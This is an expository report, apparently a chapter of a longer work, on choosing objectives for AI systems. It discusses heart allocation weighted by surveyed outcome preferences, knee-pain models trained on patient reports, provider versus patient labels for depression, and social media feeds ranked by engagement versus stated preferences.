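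Each participant then answered 10 more questions, which the researchers used to check the weights. A person's own weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, and 80.0% after leaving out the questions that people had called too close. Agreement rose to 91.2% when the researchers counted misses of up to 0.1 in utility as correct, but that margin is generous because the gap between the current and optimised policies was 0.133.

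People's preferences might not be a weighted sum, as Bergup and colleagues found in Bochum. Zilberstein and colleagues tested this by giving language models the answers and explanations of the 13 participants who had written explanations. The weighted sum correctly predicted 82.3% of those participants' 130 check answers and the best language model 79.2%, a difference of four answers. This is reasonable evidence that the explanations contained little that the weighted sum had missed, but the researchers did not try other formulas, such as one with diminishing returns.

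### How good is 0.95?

The researchers then trained a neural network to choose a recipient for each heart, using records from January to March 2019 and the average weights as its objective. They tested it on data from April to December and compared it with the current American policy, which sorts patients into 68 tiers by urgency status, blood type and distance, and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years. They also calculated the best possible allocation if every donor and patient were known in advance.

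| | Current policy | Most life years | Optimised | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate, deprived communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
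| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of hindsight utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The last row depends on where the scale starts. Waiting-list survival is about 87% in every column, and it adds about 0.21 to each utility only because the scale begins at 50%. Without this amount, the current policy's share would drop from 0.66 to about 0.39 and the optimised policy's from 0.95 to 0.91. Measuring how much of the gap between the current policy and hindsight each rule closes avoids this problem. The optimised policy closes 84% of the gap and the simple life-years rule closes 77%.

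The simple rule scored nearly as well as the optimised policy without using anyone's weights, so asking people improved the score only a little, mostly through fairness. The optimised policy gave up about a tenth of a life year per heart and raised the transplant rate by 5.4 points for deprived communities and by 3.3 points for hard-to-match patients. The survey also gave a reason to think the simple rule was sensible, since it could have shown that participants cared much more about something else.

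The sample is open to obvious objections. The researchers shared the survey with academic communities, 14 of the 26 participants had doctorates, and 15 lived in the Northeast of the United States. The published demographics do not show whether any were patients, doctors or relatives of donors. The researchers excluded another 22 people, who quit after an average of 8.3 questions. They may have been in a hurry, or they may have disliked trading deaths against miles, in which case their views probably differed from those of the people who finished. Since every answer narrows the possible weights, the researchers could have compared the two groups' early answers.

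These objections matter more for finer choices than for the comparison with the current policy. The optimised policy does better on every one of the six measures except distance, so almost any weights would favour it. If the other five weights kept their proportions, distance would need about 54% of the total weight for the current policy to come out ahead. A different sample could, however, change how much extra fairness would justify giving up a tenth of a life year.

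The life years are a bigger worry, because they account for about nine-tenths of the gain over the current policy. The researchers estimated them with Cox models, a standard statistical method for survival times, by predicting how long each patient would live with a given heart and without one. Patients who got a heart may have differed from those who kept waiting in ways that the records don't show. The researchers also fitted the models to data from 1987 to 2022, which includes the test period. The simple rule favours the highest estimates, so it will tend to pick patients whose benefit the model has overestimated, which is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. The optimised policy uses the same estimates. Its true advantage is probably smaller than 10.10 against 4.53 suggests, although the size of the difference can't be determined from the data.

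The researchers also scored each policy with the utility function they had trained one of the policies to maximise. This is a fair test of the optimisation, especially on months the network had not seen, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the result. They could easily have tested people's preferences by showing a new group the first and third columns of results, without labels, and asking which system they would rather have.

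The optimised policy does worse only on distance, with hearts travelling 121 miles further on average. At a weight of 0.04, this counts the same as losing 0.2 life years per heart, so it has little effect on the optimisation. But people presumably care about distance because longer journeys cost more and because a heart that has been outside the body for long is more likely to fail. By the researchers' own standard, that makes distance a means rather than an end. Surgeons and the people who arrange the flights might weight it very differently. After the lung decision, it would also be hard to persuade HRSA to accept a heart policy with longer journeys.

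### Questions about patients or about results

The best argument for asking about results is that a rule can look right for every pair of patients and still have consequences that nobody wants. If people always give the heart to the sicker of two patients, a policy built from their answers may use many hearts on recipients who live only briefly. Someone comparing two patients can't see this, because it depends on everybody else on the list. Weights on results also stay valid longer, because the value of a life year, unlike the right number of points for a rare blood type, doesn't depend on who else is waiting. An optimiser can also use these weights as its objective, whereas a ranking of patients is already a policy.

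Questions about patients can reveal values that totals leave out, because many people have views about how a system may treat someone, whatever the totals. Most of Freedman and colleagues' participants did not think race was an acceptable reason for giving one patient priority, and six national figures cannot express such a prohibition. An optimiser could improve all six by using an attribute that people would consider unfair. It could also ignore the time patients have already waited, which decides their order within a tier under the current heart policy but is not one of the six measures. People can also picture a patient more easily than a rise of 0.7 life years per heart, though their answers to questions about patients can still be inconsistent, as Freedman and colleagues acknowledge.

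Zilberstein and colleagues did not ask participants about individual patients or simulate a composite score like the one for lungs, so their study does not show that questions about results lead to a better policy. Questions about patients seem good for deciding which attributes a policy may use, and questions about results seem better for setting the weights that an optimiser uses within those limits. A fair trial would ask the same people both kinds of question, build a policy from each set of answers, and have a new group judge each policy's overall results and a sample of its individual decisions.

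### The stalled reform of heart allocation

The heart study dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to respond to it. There is also no obvious place to use it yet. OPTN's heart committee was designing a composite score for hearts until HRSA stopped the work in July 2025. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* explains that OPTN first had to deal with organs going to patients out of the order on the ranked list. At the committee's July meeting, members feared that years of work would go out of date and that remedies for problems with kidneys would not suit hearts (OPTN minutes, 2025). In September the chair expected a pause of months, up to about a year (OPTN minutes, 2025). In March 2026 the group working on out-of-order allocation was only starting to plan how to carry out its recommendations (OPTN, 2026).

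In the meantime the committee has turned to exceptions, which let doctors argue that a patient deserves a higher status than the written criteria allow. According to the July minutes, over 60% of adult patients in status 1, the most urgent, were there by exception. Practice also varies between hospitals. Rushakoff, DeVore and colleagues (2026) found that, at the ten busiest heart transplant centres, the share of patients whose final status was 1 ranged from 3.6% to 16.4%. Doctors would probably look for ways to argue for higher priority under an optimised policy too, and a simulator that replays the events of 2019 can't predict how they would do it.

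## Models trained on what patients report

A doctor deciding whether to offer knee surgery can look at an X-ray and ask how much the knee hurts. The X-ray often doesn't match the pain. Some people with badly damaged knees feel little pain, and many with nearly normal X-rays feel a lot. Most AI models for knees learn from what doctors see or do, but a few learn from what patients say, which changes the model's purpose.

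### How a questionnaire turns pain into a number

Researchers training a model on pain need a number for it, and they usually get one from a standard questionnaire. For knees, a common choice is the Knee injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score (KOOS), which dates from 1998. The designers of such a questionnaire first decide what to measure, then collect candidate questions from older questionnaires, clinicians and patients. They try the questions on a small group and drop those that people misread or that add nothing.

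KOOS has separate scores for pain, other symptoms, daily activities, sport and quality of life. The pain part has nine questions. One asks how often the knee hurts, and the others ask how much it hurts in particular situations, such as straightening it fully or climbing stairs. Each answer counts from 0 (best) to 4 (worst), so the worst possible total is 36:

score = 100 − 100 × (sum of the nine answers) / 36

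A score of 100 means no pain. Somebody who chooses the second-best answer every time scores 75.

Researchers then validate the questionnaire. They give it twice to people whose knees have not changed, to check that the scores stay nearly the same. They compare it with other measures of pain, which should agree with it. They also give it before and after a treatment known to work, to see whether the score rises.

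A questionnaire can pass all these tests and still mislead people who only read the labels on its scores. Knee researchers commonly count a KOOS pain score of 86.1 or below as severe pain, but a patient with mild pain in five of the nine situations and none in the others scores 86.1. The nine questions also count equally, although a patient whose knee keeps her awake might care about that far more than about pain when twisting. KOOS records how patients are doing on things its designers chose to ask about, but it doesn't ask for their preferences.

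### Input, label or endpoint

These scores can be an input from which an AI model makes its prediction, the label it learns to predict, or the endpoint by which researchers judge the finished system. To use them as an endpoint, researchers might compare the pain scores of patients whose doctors used the system with those of patients whose doctors did not.

If the developers of the hospital software that ranked patients by future cost had added pain scores to its inputs, it might have predicted costs a little better, but it would still have ranked patients by cost. Using pain as the label would have made it rank them by pain. Using pain as the endpoint would not have changed the ranking at first, but the developers would have learned whether the programme relieved anybody's pain, and could have changed the objective if it didn't.

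Reviews suggest that patient-reported outcomes are common as model inputs and less common as labels. *Machine learning models including patient-reported outcome data in oncology* (Krepper, Cesari and colleagues, 2024) found 52 cancer studies published up to December 2022 that used them. Of these, 36 used them as inputs and 32 as outcomes to predict, including 16 that did both. The other 20 studies with patient-reported inputs predicted something else, most often survival. The review excluded cancer models that didn't use patients' reports, so such labels are less common among all cancer models than among these 52 studies.

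In other areas the share is much smaller. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a review covering research up to June 2026, found 33 studies. Two predicted only worsening symptoms, 14 predicted damage visible in images, eight predicted surgery, and nine combined several outcomes. Part of the reason is the available data. According to slides on knee pain from the National Academies, every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays paired with the patient's experience of pain are much harder to find.

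Using patient reports as endpoints is harder still, because someone has to put the system into use and then follow the patients. *A narrative review of the use of PROMs and machine learning* (Pruski, Willis and Withers, 2025) covers 73 studies that combined patient-reported outcome questionnaires with machine learning, but it is mostly about predicting how patients will fare after treatment, which uses the questionnaires as labels and inputs rather than endpoints. The studies used 133 different questionnaires, which makes their results difficult to compare, and no single machine learning method came out best.

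### Learning from knee pain

Black Americans report considerably more knee pain than White Americans, even when radiologists grade their X-rays the same. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress or isolation, or from something inside it that the grades miss. Doctors would treat the first kind of pain with psychological and social support, and the second with physiotherapy, drugs or surgery.

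Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Nature Medicine*, tried to separate these explanations by training a model on the pain patients reported. The standard measure of knee osteoarthritis, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, runs from 0 to 4 and summarises features such as bony growths and narrowing of the joint. Its inventors developed it in the 1950s on White British patients. It is also rather subjective. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* cites studies in which agreement between readers ranged from 0.56 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

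The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Participants had X-rays and filled in KOOS at the start and yearly for four years. Pierson and colleagues used 2,877 people to train and tune a neural network and kept another 1,295 for validation. They did not look at the validation results until the model was final.

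The network received only the X-ray and learned to predict the KOOS pain score for each knee. To steer it towards medically meaningful features, the researchers also had it predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features of the image. The quantity it minimised was:

(pain − predicted pain)² + λ × (sum of squared errors on the 19 features)

The researchers chose the weight λ by how well the network then predicted pain. Doctors' readings therefore still helped train the model, but only as a means of predicting what patients reported.

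They then used a regression to estimate how much of the gap in pain between groups remained among people with equally severe knees. They measured severity once by the radiologists' grade and once by the model's score. All results are for the validation group.

| Gap in KOOS pain score between | No adjustment | Adjusted for grade | Adjusted for model's score | Explained by grade | Explained by model's score |
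|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Incomes below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Patients without and with a degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

A 10.6-point gap is the same as answering nearly four of the nine questions one step worse. The 43% has a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 56%, so the advantage over the grades is unlikely to be due to chance.

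The model was much worse at predicting how much pain a particular person was in, accounting for 16% of the variation in pain, against 10% for the grades. That is enough to study average differences between groups, as Pierson and colleagues intended, but a low score is weak evidence about whether an individual's knee hurts.

### Who would be offered surgery

Formal guidelines for knee replacement require only some evidence of damage on the X-ray, but patients with higher grades of damage are more likely to get the operation. In these data, Black patients' odds of having had knee surgery were 0.78 times those of other patients, and their odds of taking opioids were 2.17 times as high.

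Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that considers a knee for surgery if the patient reports severe pain and the grade is at least 3. They then replaced the grade with the model's score, divided into five categories of the same sizes as the grades so that the total number of knees classed as severe stayed the same. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, and the share that were in severe pain but didn't qualify fell from 51% to 40%.

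The new categories matched the old ones only 49% of the time, so some knees that radiologists had graded as severe fell below the cutoff. It is unknown whether the new categories would be a better way to allocate operations. Pierson and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative because they had no records of how surgeons decided, and they didn't test whether the patients who newly qualified would benefit. The cost audit left a similar question open.

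It's also fair to ask why a patient who says her knee hurts should need an X-ray to confirm it. The model's main use is to counter the argument that her pain must have some other cause because the X-ray looks fine. But a hospital could also treat a low score as a reason to doubt patients. That would be a serious mistake, because the model leaves 84% of the variation in pain unexplained. Even under the simulated rule, two in five of Black patients' knees were in severe pain but didn't qualify.

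### Beer, beans and the same X-rays

*The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (Hill, Koback and Schilling, 2024) made the knee result look less secure. The researchers trained ResNet18, the type of network Pierson and colleagues had used, to predict from Osteoarthritis Initiative knee X-rays which patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where 0.5 is guessing.

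Nothing in a knee shows whether a person eats beans, and Hill and colleagues traced the predictions from knee X-rays to several confounding variables in the images. They found that preprocessing could not simply remove these variables. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, they included differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site, and a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers blocked one of these clues, the network used another.

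Suppose people at one site eat fewer beans and the site's machine produces slightly darker images. A network can then predict bean-eating from image darkness. The same could happen with pain. If Black participants were concentrated at particular sites, a network that recognised those sites would predict more pain there, and its score would appear to explain part of the racial gap in pain without measuring anything about knees.

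Pierson and colleagues had anticipated some of this. Their best check was to train the network on four of the study's five sites and test it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. A network can't exploit the marks of a site it never trained on. On average, the model's score still explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grades. The check matters because, as *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* notes, models that depend on shortcuts often fail on other scanners or populations.

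The score still predicted pain after they controlled for site, time point, age, sex, body mass index, injuries, smoking, drinking and other factors, though the strength of the relationship fell from 0.94 to 0.77, where 1 would mean that a one-point difference in the score goes with a one-point difference in pain. They also blanked out one small region of an X-ray at a time and recorded how far the prediction moved, to make a heatmap of the regions that influenced it most. These were in and around the correct knee joint. *RoentMod* describes two other approaches, which are testing for a specific shortcut and changing one feature of an image to see whether the prediction moves. Pierson and colleagues did not edit individual features, such as a bony growth, which could have shown more directly what the network responded to.

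The harder problem is that the network may partly recognise a patient's race from the X-ray. If so, it can learn that Black patients report more pain, and adjusting for its score will then shrink the racial gap automatically. Pierson and colleagues showed that the score predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial, income and educational group, so it was doing more than recognising group membership. But recognising race could still have contributed to the 43%.

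Pierson and colleagues also retrained the network without any Black patients. Its score then explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse samples. They conclude that a network trained on diverse data learns about sources of pain that are more common in underserved groups. The drop would also be expected if the diverse networks had partly learned to recognise race. A network that never trained on a Black patient could not have learned to link Black patients with greater pain, so the share of the gap it explained, about a fifth, is a more cautious estimate. Both this share and the 31% from the test on unfamiliar sites are well above what the grades explained.

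So the checks account for machines and sites fairly well, but less well for traits of the patients themselves. They also can't show that what the network detects causes the pain. Someone who has favoured a sore leg for years may have thinner bone or weaker muscle around that knee because of the pain. Stanford HAI described the study under the heading "A Definitive Answer", but the paper says that the researchers could not tell which features the network used and that the findings needed validation in other populations.

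Independent tests of this kind are scarce in knee research. In the 2026 review, 97% of the studies had trained their models on the Osteoarthritis Initiative and only 27% had tested them on outside data. The Multicentre Osteoarthritis Study is a different cohort with suitable data. Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues (2018) used it in *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* to test how well X-ray features distinguish painful knees from others, though with an older type of model and before Pierson and colleagues published theirs. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* trained a model on the cohort's 3,026 patients and tested it on the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The pain model, which was trained on the Osteoarthritis Initiative, could likewise be tested on the Multicentre Osteoarthritis Study.

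The label in that last study was whether a patient later had a knee replaced. Models that predict surgery had the highest median AUC in the 2026 review, 0.87, compared with 0.79 for those that predict symptoms. But the review warns that surgery also depends on factors besides disease, such as access to care. A model trained on past operations could score well partly by predicting that Black patients would get fewer of them.

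### Whose account of depression

A diagnosis of depression depends on what patients tell a clinician and how the clinician interprets it, because an X-ray can't show the condition. Yet in a review of 19 studies that predicted depression from medical records, only one had used patients' own answers as the label. In the preprint *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, Tonge and Adams (2026) tested how much the choice of label matters, using records of 644,387 adults at American community health centres from 2012 to 2019.

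The researchers trained the same kind of model, a single decision tree, on three labels. The first was a depression diagnosis in the patient's record. The second was a score of 26 or 27 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that asks how often the patient has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. The third required both. The table gives the results on the 30% of patients held back for testing.

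| Label | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's diagnosis | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Patient's score | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the label whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of the model's positive predictions that are right, and F1 combines it with sensitivity.

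The provider model looks far better in the last two columns, but almost all of that advantage comes from how common each label was. About 19% of patients had a diagnosis of depression and only 1.3% had a score of 26 or 27. With sensitivity s, specificity c and a share p of people who have the label, positive predictive value is:

sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

For the patient model, this gives (0.28 × 0.013) / (0.28 × 0.013 + 0.13 × 0.987), or about 0.03, as in the table. If 19% of patients had that label and the model were no better or worse at identifying them, the result would be about 0.33. The AUCs, which don't depend on how common a label is, are nearly identical.

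Each model's metrics come from comparing it with its own label, so even a larger difference would not have shown which model was better at finding depressed patients. Imagine that doctors diagnose 40 out of every 100 depressed patients, and that all 40 are women. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would score 100% against the doctors' diagnoses and miss every depressed man. A second model, trained on patients' answers, would score lower if it found most of the depressed men and women but made some mistakes. The first model would have the better metrics because predicting what doctors write down can be easier than predicting who is ill, just as the hospital software was good at predicting costs.

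There are signs that something like this happens. Among patients with the highest PHQ-9 scores, only 44.5% had a diagnosis of depression in their records. Tonge and Adams found that being recorded as White was among the five most influential facts for the provider model, but not for the other two. They cite earlier research in which doctors were less likely to diagnose or address mental health problems in Black patients than in White patients, a gap larger than any difference in how common the problems were. The models that used patients' scores also relied on demographics such as age and marital status.

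The patient label was also flawed. Tonge and Adams chose the extreme cutoff because physical illness can raise PHQ-9 scores through symptoms such as fatigue and poor sleep. But under that cutoff a patient who scores 25 counts as not depressed, and 58,238 people in the sample scored between 20 and 25, a range usually classified as severe. When the researchers lowered the cutoff to 20, the patient model's sensitivity rose to 0.49, above the provider model's 0.33, but its specificity and F1 were still no better.

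To choose between the labels, researchers would need to score every model against a separate measure, such as long diagnostic interviews with a sample of patients. They would also have to decide what the model is for. The provider's diagnosis is the right label for a clinic that wants to forecast its billing, but a very poor one for a clinic that wants to find people whose depression doctors have missed, because it marks those people as healthy.

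### Reports that are missing or hard to compare

A model trained on patients' reports can learn only from people who answered. Tonge and Adams began with over 5 million patients and kept those with a usable PHQ-9 score. Pierson and colleagues dropped 13% of participants because a pain score, an X-ray or some other item was missing. Missing data does little harm if the gaps are random, but they often aren't, since someone who is very depressed may not have the energy to fill in a form.

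Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients are depressed, and half of them complete the questionnaire, while 90% of the other 700 do. Then 19% of respondents (150 of 780) will be depressed, compared with 30% of all patients. A model trained on these answers will tend to underestimate everybody's risk. Researchers often fill gaps by estimating the missing values from people with similar records, but that doesn't help if those who didn't answer differ in ways the records don't show. Platforms that train their feeds on survey answers have the same problem, with far lower response rates. Readers often can't tell how a study handled missing answers. Krepper and colleagues found that only 13 of the 52 cancer studies clearly described how they had prepared their data, which includes the treatment of missing values.

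The health centres in the depression study used many different forms to ask about social needs such as food and housing, and changed the forms over the years. Tonge and Adams left some of these questions out of the models because too few patients had answered them. The models still included some information on hardship, including patients' income relative to the federal poverty level and whether they worried about food running out.

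Even complete answers may not be comparable, because one person's "moderate" pain may be another's "severe". This matters most if the differences follow group lines, because the label then contains a systematic error. In the knee study, Pierson and colleagues checked whether the relationship between severity and reported pain differed between groups and found no clear difference. That makes it less likely that one group's answers rise more steeply with damage, but it can't rule out a constant difference. If one group reported every level of pain six points worse than another, the regression would include those six points in the gap. The 6.1 points remaining after adjusting for the model's score could therefore be pain from outside the knee, damage that X-rays don't show, a difference in how people use the scale, or a mixture.

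Questionnaire designers look for this by comparing people from different groups who have the same total score. If one group is much more likely to report pain on the stairs, that question works differently for them. However, this method also misses a constant shift across all the questions, because it uses the total to decide who is comparable. Asking everybody to rate the pain of the same fictional patient can help, since differences in those ratings must come from how people use the scale. Such differences are a reason to test a questionnaire, not to discard what particular groups say. According to Tonge and Adams, clinicians sometimes cite patients' low education or linguistic diversity as a reason to distrust their answers, although studies have found that the PHQ-9 performs similarly across racial and ethnic groups.

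People's standards can also change over time, which researchers call response shift. Someone whose knee has slowly worsened for ten years may get used to it and keep giving the same answers. This is a particular problem when patients' reports are the endpoint, because a treatment can change their standards as well as their pain. For example, a patient might score 50 on KOOS before an operation and 75 afterwards. When asked again how her knee was before the operation, she gives answers that score 40, because she had forgotten what a good knee felt like when she first answered. Her improvement is 25 points from her original score, but 35 if she judges both times by her new standard. The second figure relies on her memory, which may exaggerate how bad her knee was, so a trial that reports only one figure could make the system look better or worse than it is.

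## Experiments on social media feeds: clicks against stated preferences

Social media platforms learn about their users without the yearly questionnaires the knee researchers needed, because they record what users click, share and linger on. Most platforms choose posts mainly by predicting these actions. Since 2023, several research teams have tested whether users want the posts chosen this way, and what happens when a feed orders posts by something else.

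### How platforms rank posts

According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, users of Twitter, now called X, write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred of them. The platform's software removes clearly illegal material, selects candidate posts for each user, and then ranks them.

The objective for the last step is a weighted sum, like the clinic's. Models predict the probability P that this particular user will like a post, reply to it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

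score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

In April 2023 Twitter's ranking formula covered ten actions, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), an account of a workshop with people from seven large platforms, reports that such formulas often have hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

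Suppose that a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a share 5, and that a user has three candidate posts.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(share) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Insult aimed at a political party | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.10 |
| Explanation of a local planning vote | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The insult ranks first, although it is the post this user is least likely to like. Most of its score comes from replies, and the formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one. Something like this may be happening on X. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* finds that X's feed amplifies content that conflicts with many users' own values, particularly Democrats'. The proposed explanation is that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm learns from those replies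 to show them more such posts. According to the paper, this explanation is consistent with its data but still needs a causal test.

Changing the weights can help. In 2021, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for their predicted comments and shares. Under that rule, the insult would score 0.10 and the planning post 0.12, so the insult would drop to last place. But every term would still be a predicted action. Like the clinic, the platform has left out a goal, because no term measures whether the user was glad to have seen the post.

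### Adding a survey to the formula

To measure that goal, the platform can ask a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" under a small random sample of posts. It then trains a new model to predict the answers from the post's content, the user's history and the engagement the post has received. The platform can use this model to predict how every user would answer for every post, including those it never asks about, and add the prediction to the formula as another term.

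Suppose the model predicts a 0.60 chance of a "yes" for the photo, 0.20 for the insult and 0.70 for the planning post.

| Post | No survey term | Survey weight 1 | Survey weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.55 | 1.15 | 1.75 |
| Insult aimed at a political party | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Explanation of a local planning vote | 0.37 | 1.07 | 1.77 |

Giving the surveys a weight of 2 reverses the order of the posts completely, but a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses surveys in ranking while its users see the same posts in the same order.

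Real predictions also vary much less than these. One platform told the workshop that the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically around 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. If such a model is well calibrated, its predictions vary only a fifth as much as people's answers do. Moving each of the three predictions to a fifth of its distance from 0.5 gives 0.52, 0.44 and 0.54, and the photo then ranks above the insult only once the weight reaches about 6.9, compared with 1.4 before. Raising the weight that far also gives the model's mistakes more influence. Several platforms added that the same model worked better for some users and subjects than for others, with cats and politics as the example.

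Surveys have one statistical advantage over clicks, because a random sample also reaches ordinary users, provided they answer. A small fraction of users produces most of the engagement on a platform, and people can coordinate to inflate it.

### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues tested how far Twitter's ranking matched what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, as in a reverse-chronological feed. Participants rated the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the author's leaning and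 hostility to the other side.

The chronological feed is a good baseline because it already reflects whom people choose to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, both feeds will be angry, so any difference between them comes from the algorithm. The table gives the difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed typically vary. A positive number means the engagement feed has more of the measured quality.

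| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

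Readers felt slightly happier with the algorithm (+0.12), but their anger rose by more (+0.27). The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether their feeds bring users back.

The last two rows compare clicks directly with stated preferences. Across all tweets, users liked the algorithm's choices a little better than the chronological ones, but for political tweets they liked the algorithm's choices less. This supports a narrower criticism of engagement ranking than the usual one, because the ranking does a fair job of finding what people want in general but a poor job with political posts.

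Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed. They gave each of the roughly 20 tweets shown to a person a score of 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. Its tweets were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement feed. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

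A feed can become more one-sided in this way without showing more tweets from the reader's own side. Suppose that ten tweets include three from the reader's side and three from the other. Replacing two of the opposing tweets with pictures of dogs raises the reader's side from half of the political tweets to three-quarters. Milli and colleagues describe this as a possible drawback of ranking by stated preferences but have not established it, and readers felt no differently about either side with the simulated feed than with the engagement feed. They also cite research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues that found the opposite for race and religion, where engagement ranking increased exposure to people's own group and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. This may be because people are embarrassed by a habit of favouring their own race but comfortable favouring their own party.

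A small change to how the simulation broke ties removed most of the problem. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, and the simulation had broken ties at random. When the researchers broke them in favour of the less hostile tweet, hostile content fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided. However, the researchers chose this rule without users having asked for it.

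The simulation overstates what a real feed could achieve in one respect, because it used people's actual answers and a platform would have to rely on rough predictions. It understates it in another, because it could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already picked for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other political side that users would welcome. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the audit can't show whether people would have spent less time on it.

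### Asking about values instead of posts

No platform can ask users about every post, so another approach is to ask for their general priorities and apply those to all posts. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built feeds this way using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, such as caring, tradition, wealth and novelty. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each value. The model's scores were slightly closer to the average of several human raters than a single rater's scores usually were. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's total score was the weighted sum. For example, if a user sets caring to 1, wealth to −1 and the other values to 0, a post that scores 5 on caring and 2 on wealth gets a total of 3.

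The researchers tested whether people could recognise a feed re-ranked by values. In the first study, 141 X users filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. They then saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and had to say which was which. They were right 76.1% of the time. In the second study, 250 people set the weights on the values themselves with sliders. They were right 72.6% of the time if they had moved only one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more.

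Guessing would give 50%. If people guess whenever they can't tell, 76.1% means that they could tell in about half of the trials, and 61.5% means that they could tell in less than a quarter. A person who sets several weights may therefore have little idea whether the feed is following those weights.

The order of the value-based feeds had almost no relation to X's order (a rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 would be identical). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as evidence that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That's a weak inference, because sorting the same posts alphabetically would probably also give a correlation near zero. Asking people which feed they would rather read would have been more useful. Someone can care deeply about tradition without wanting to read many posts about it, and the weights people chose for their feeds matched their questionnaire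 answers only loosely (an average correlation of 0.39).

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* looked more closely at how such priorities differ from behaviour, with 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave clearly more coins to reliable sources but had not engaged with them more. The researchers interviewed only people who showed a gap, defined as reacting to low-quality news after giving it no more than one coin, and excluded the four who did not. The study therefore can't show how common the gap is. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, since one careless tap was enough to count as a gap.

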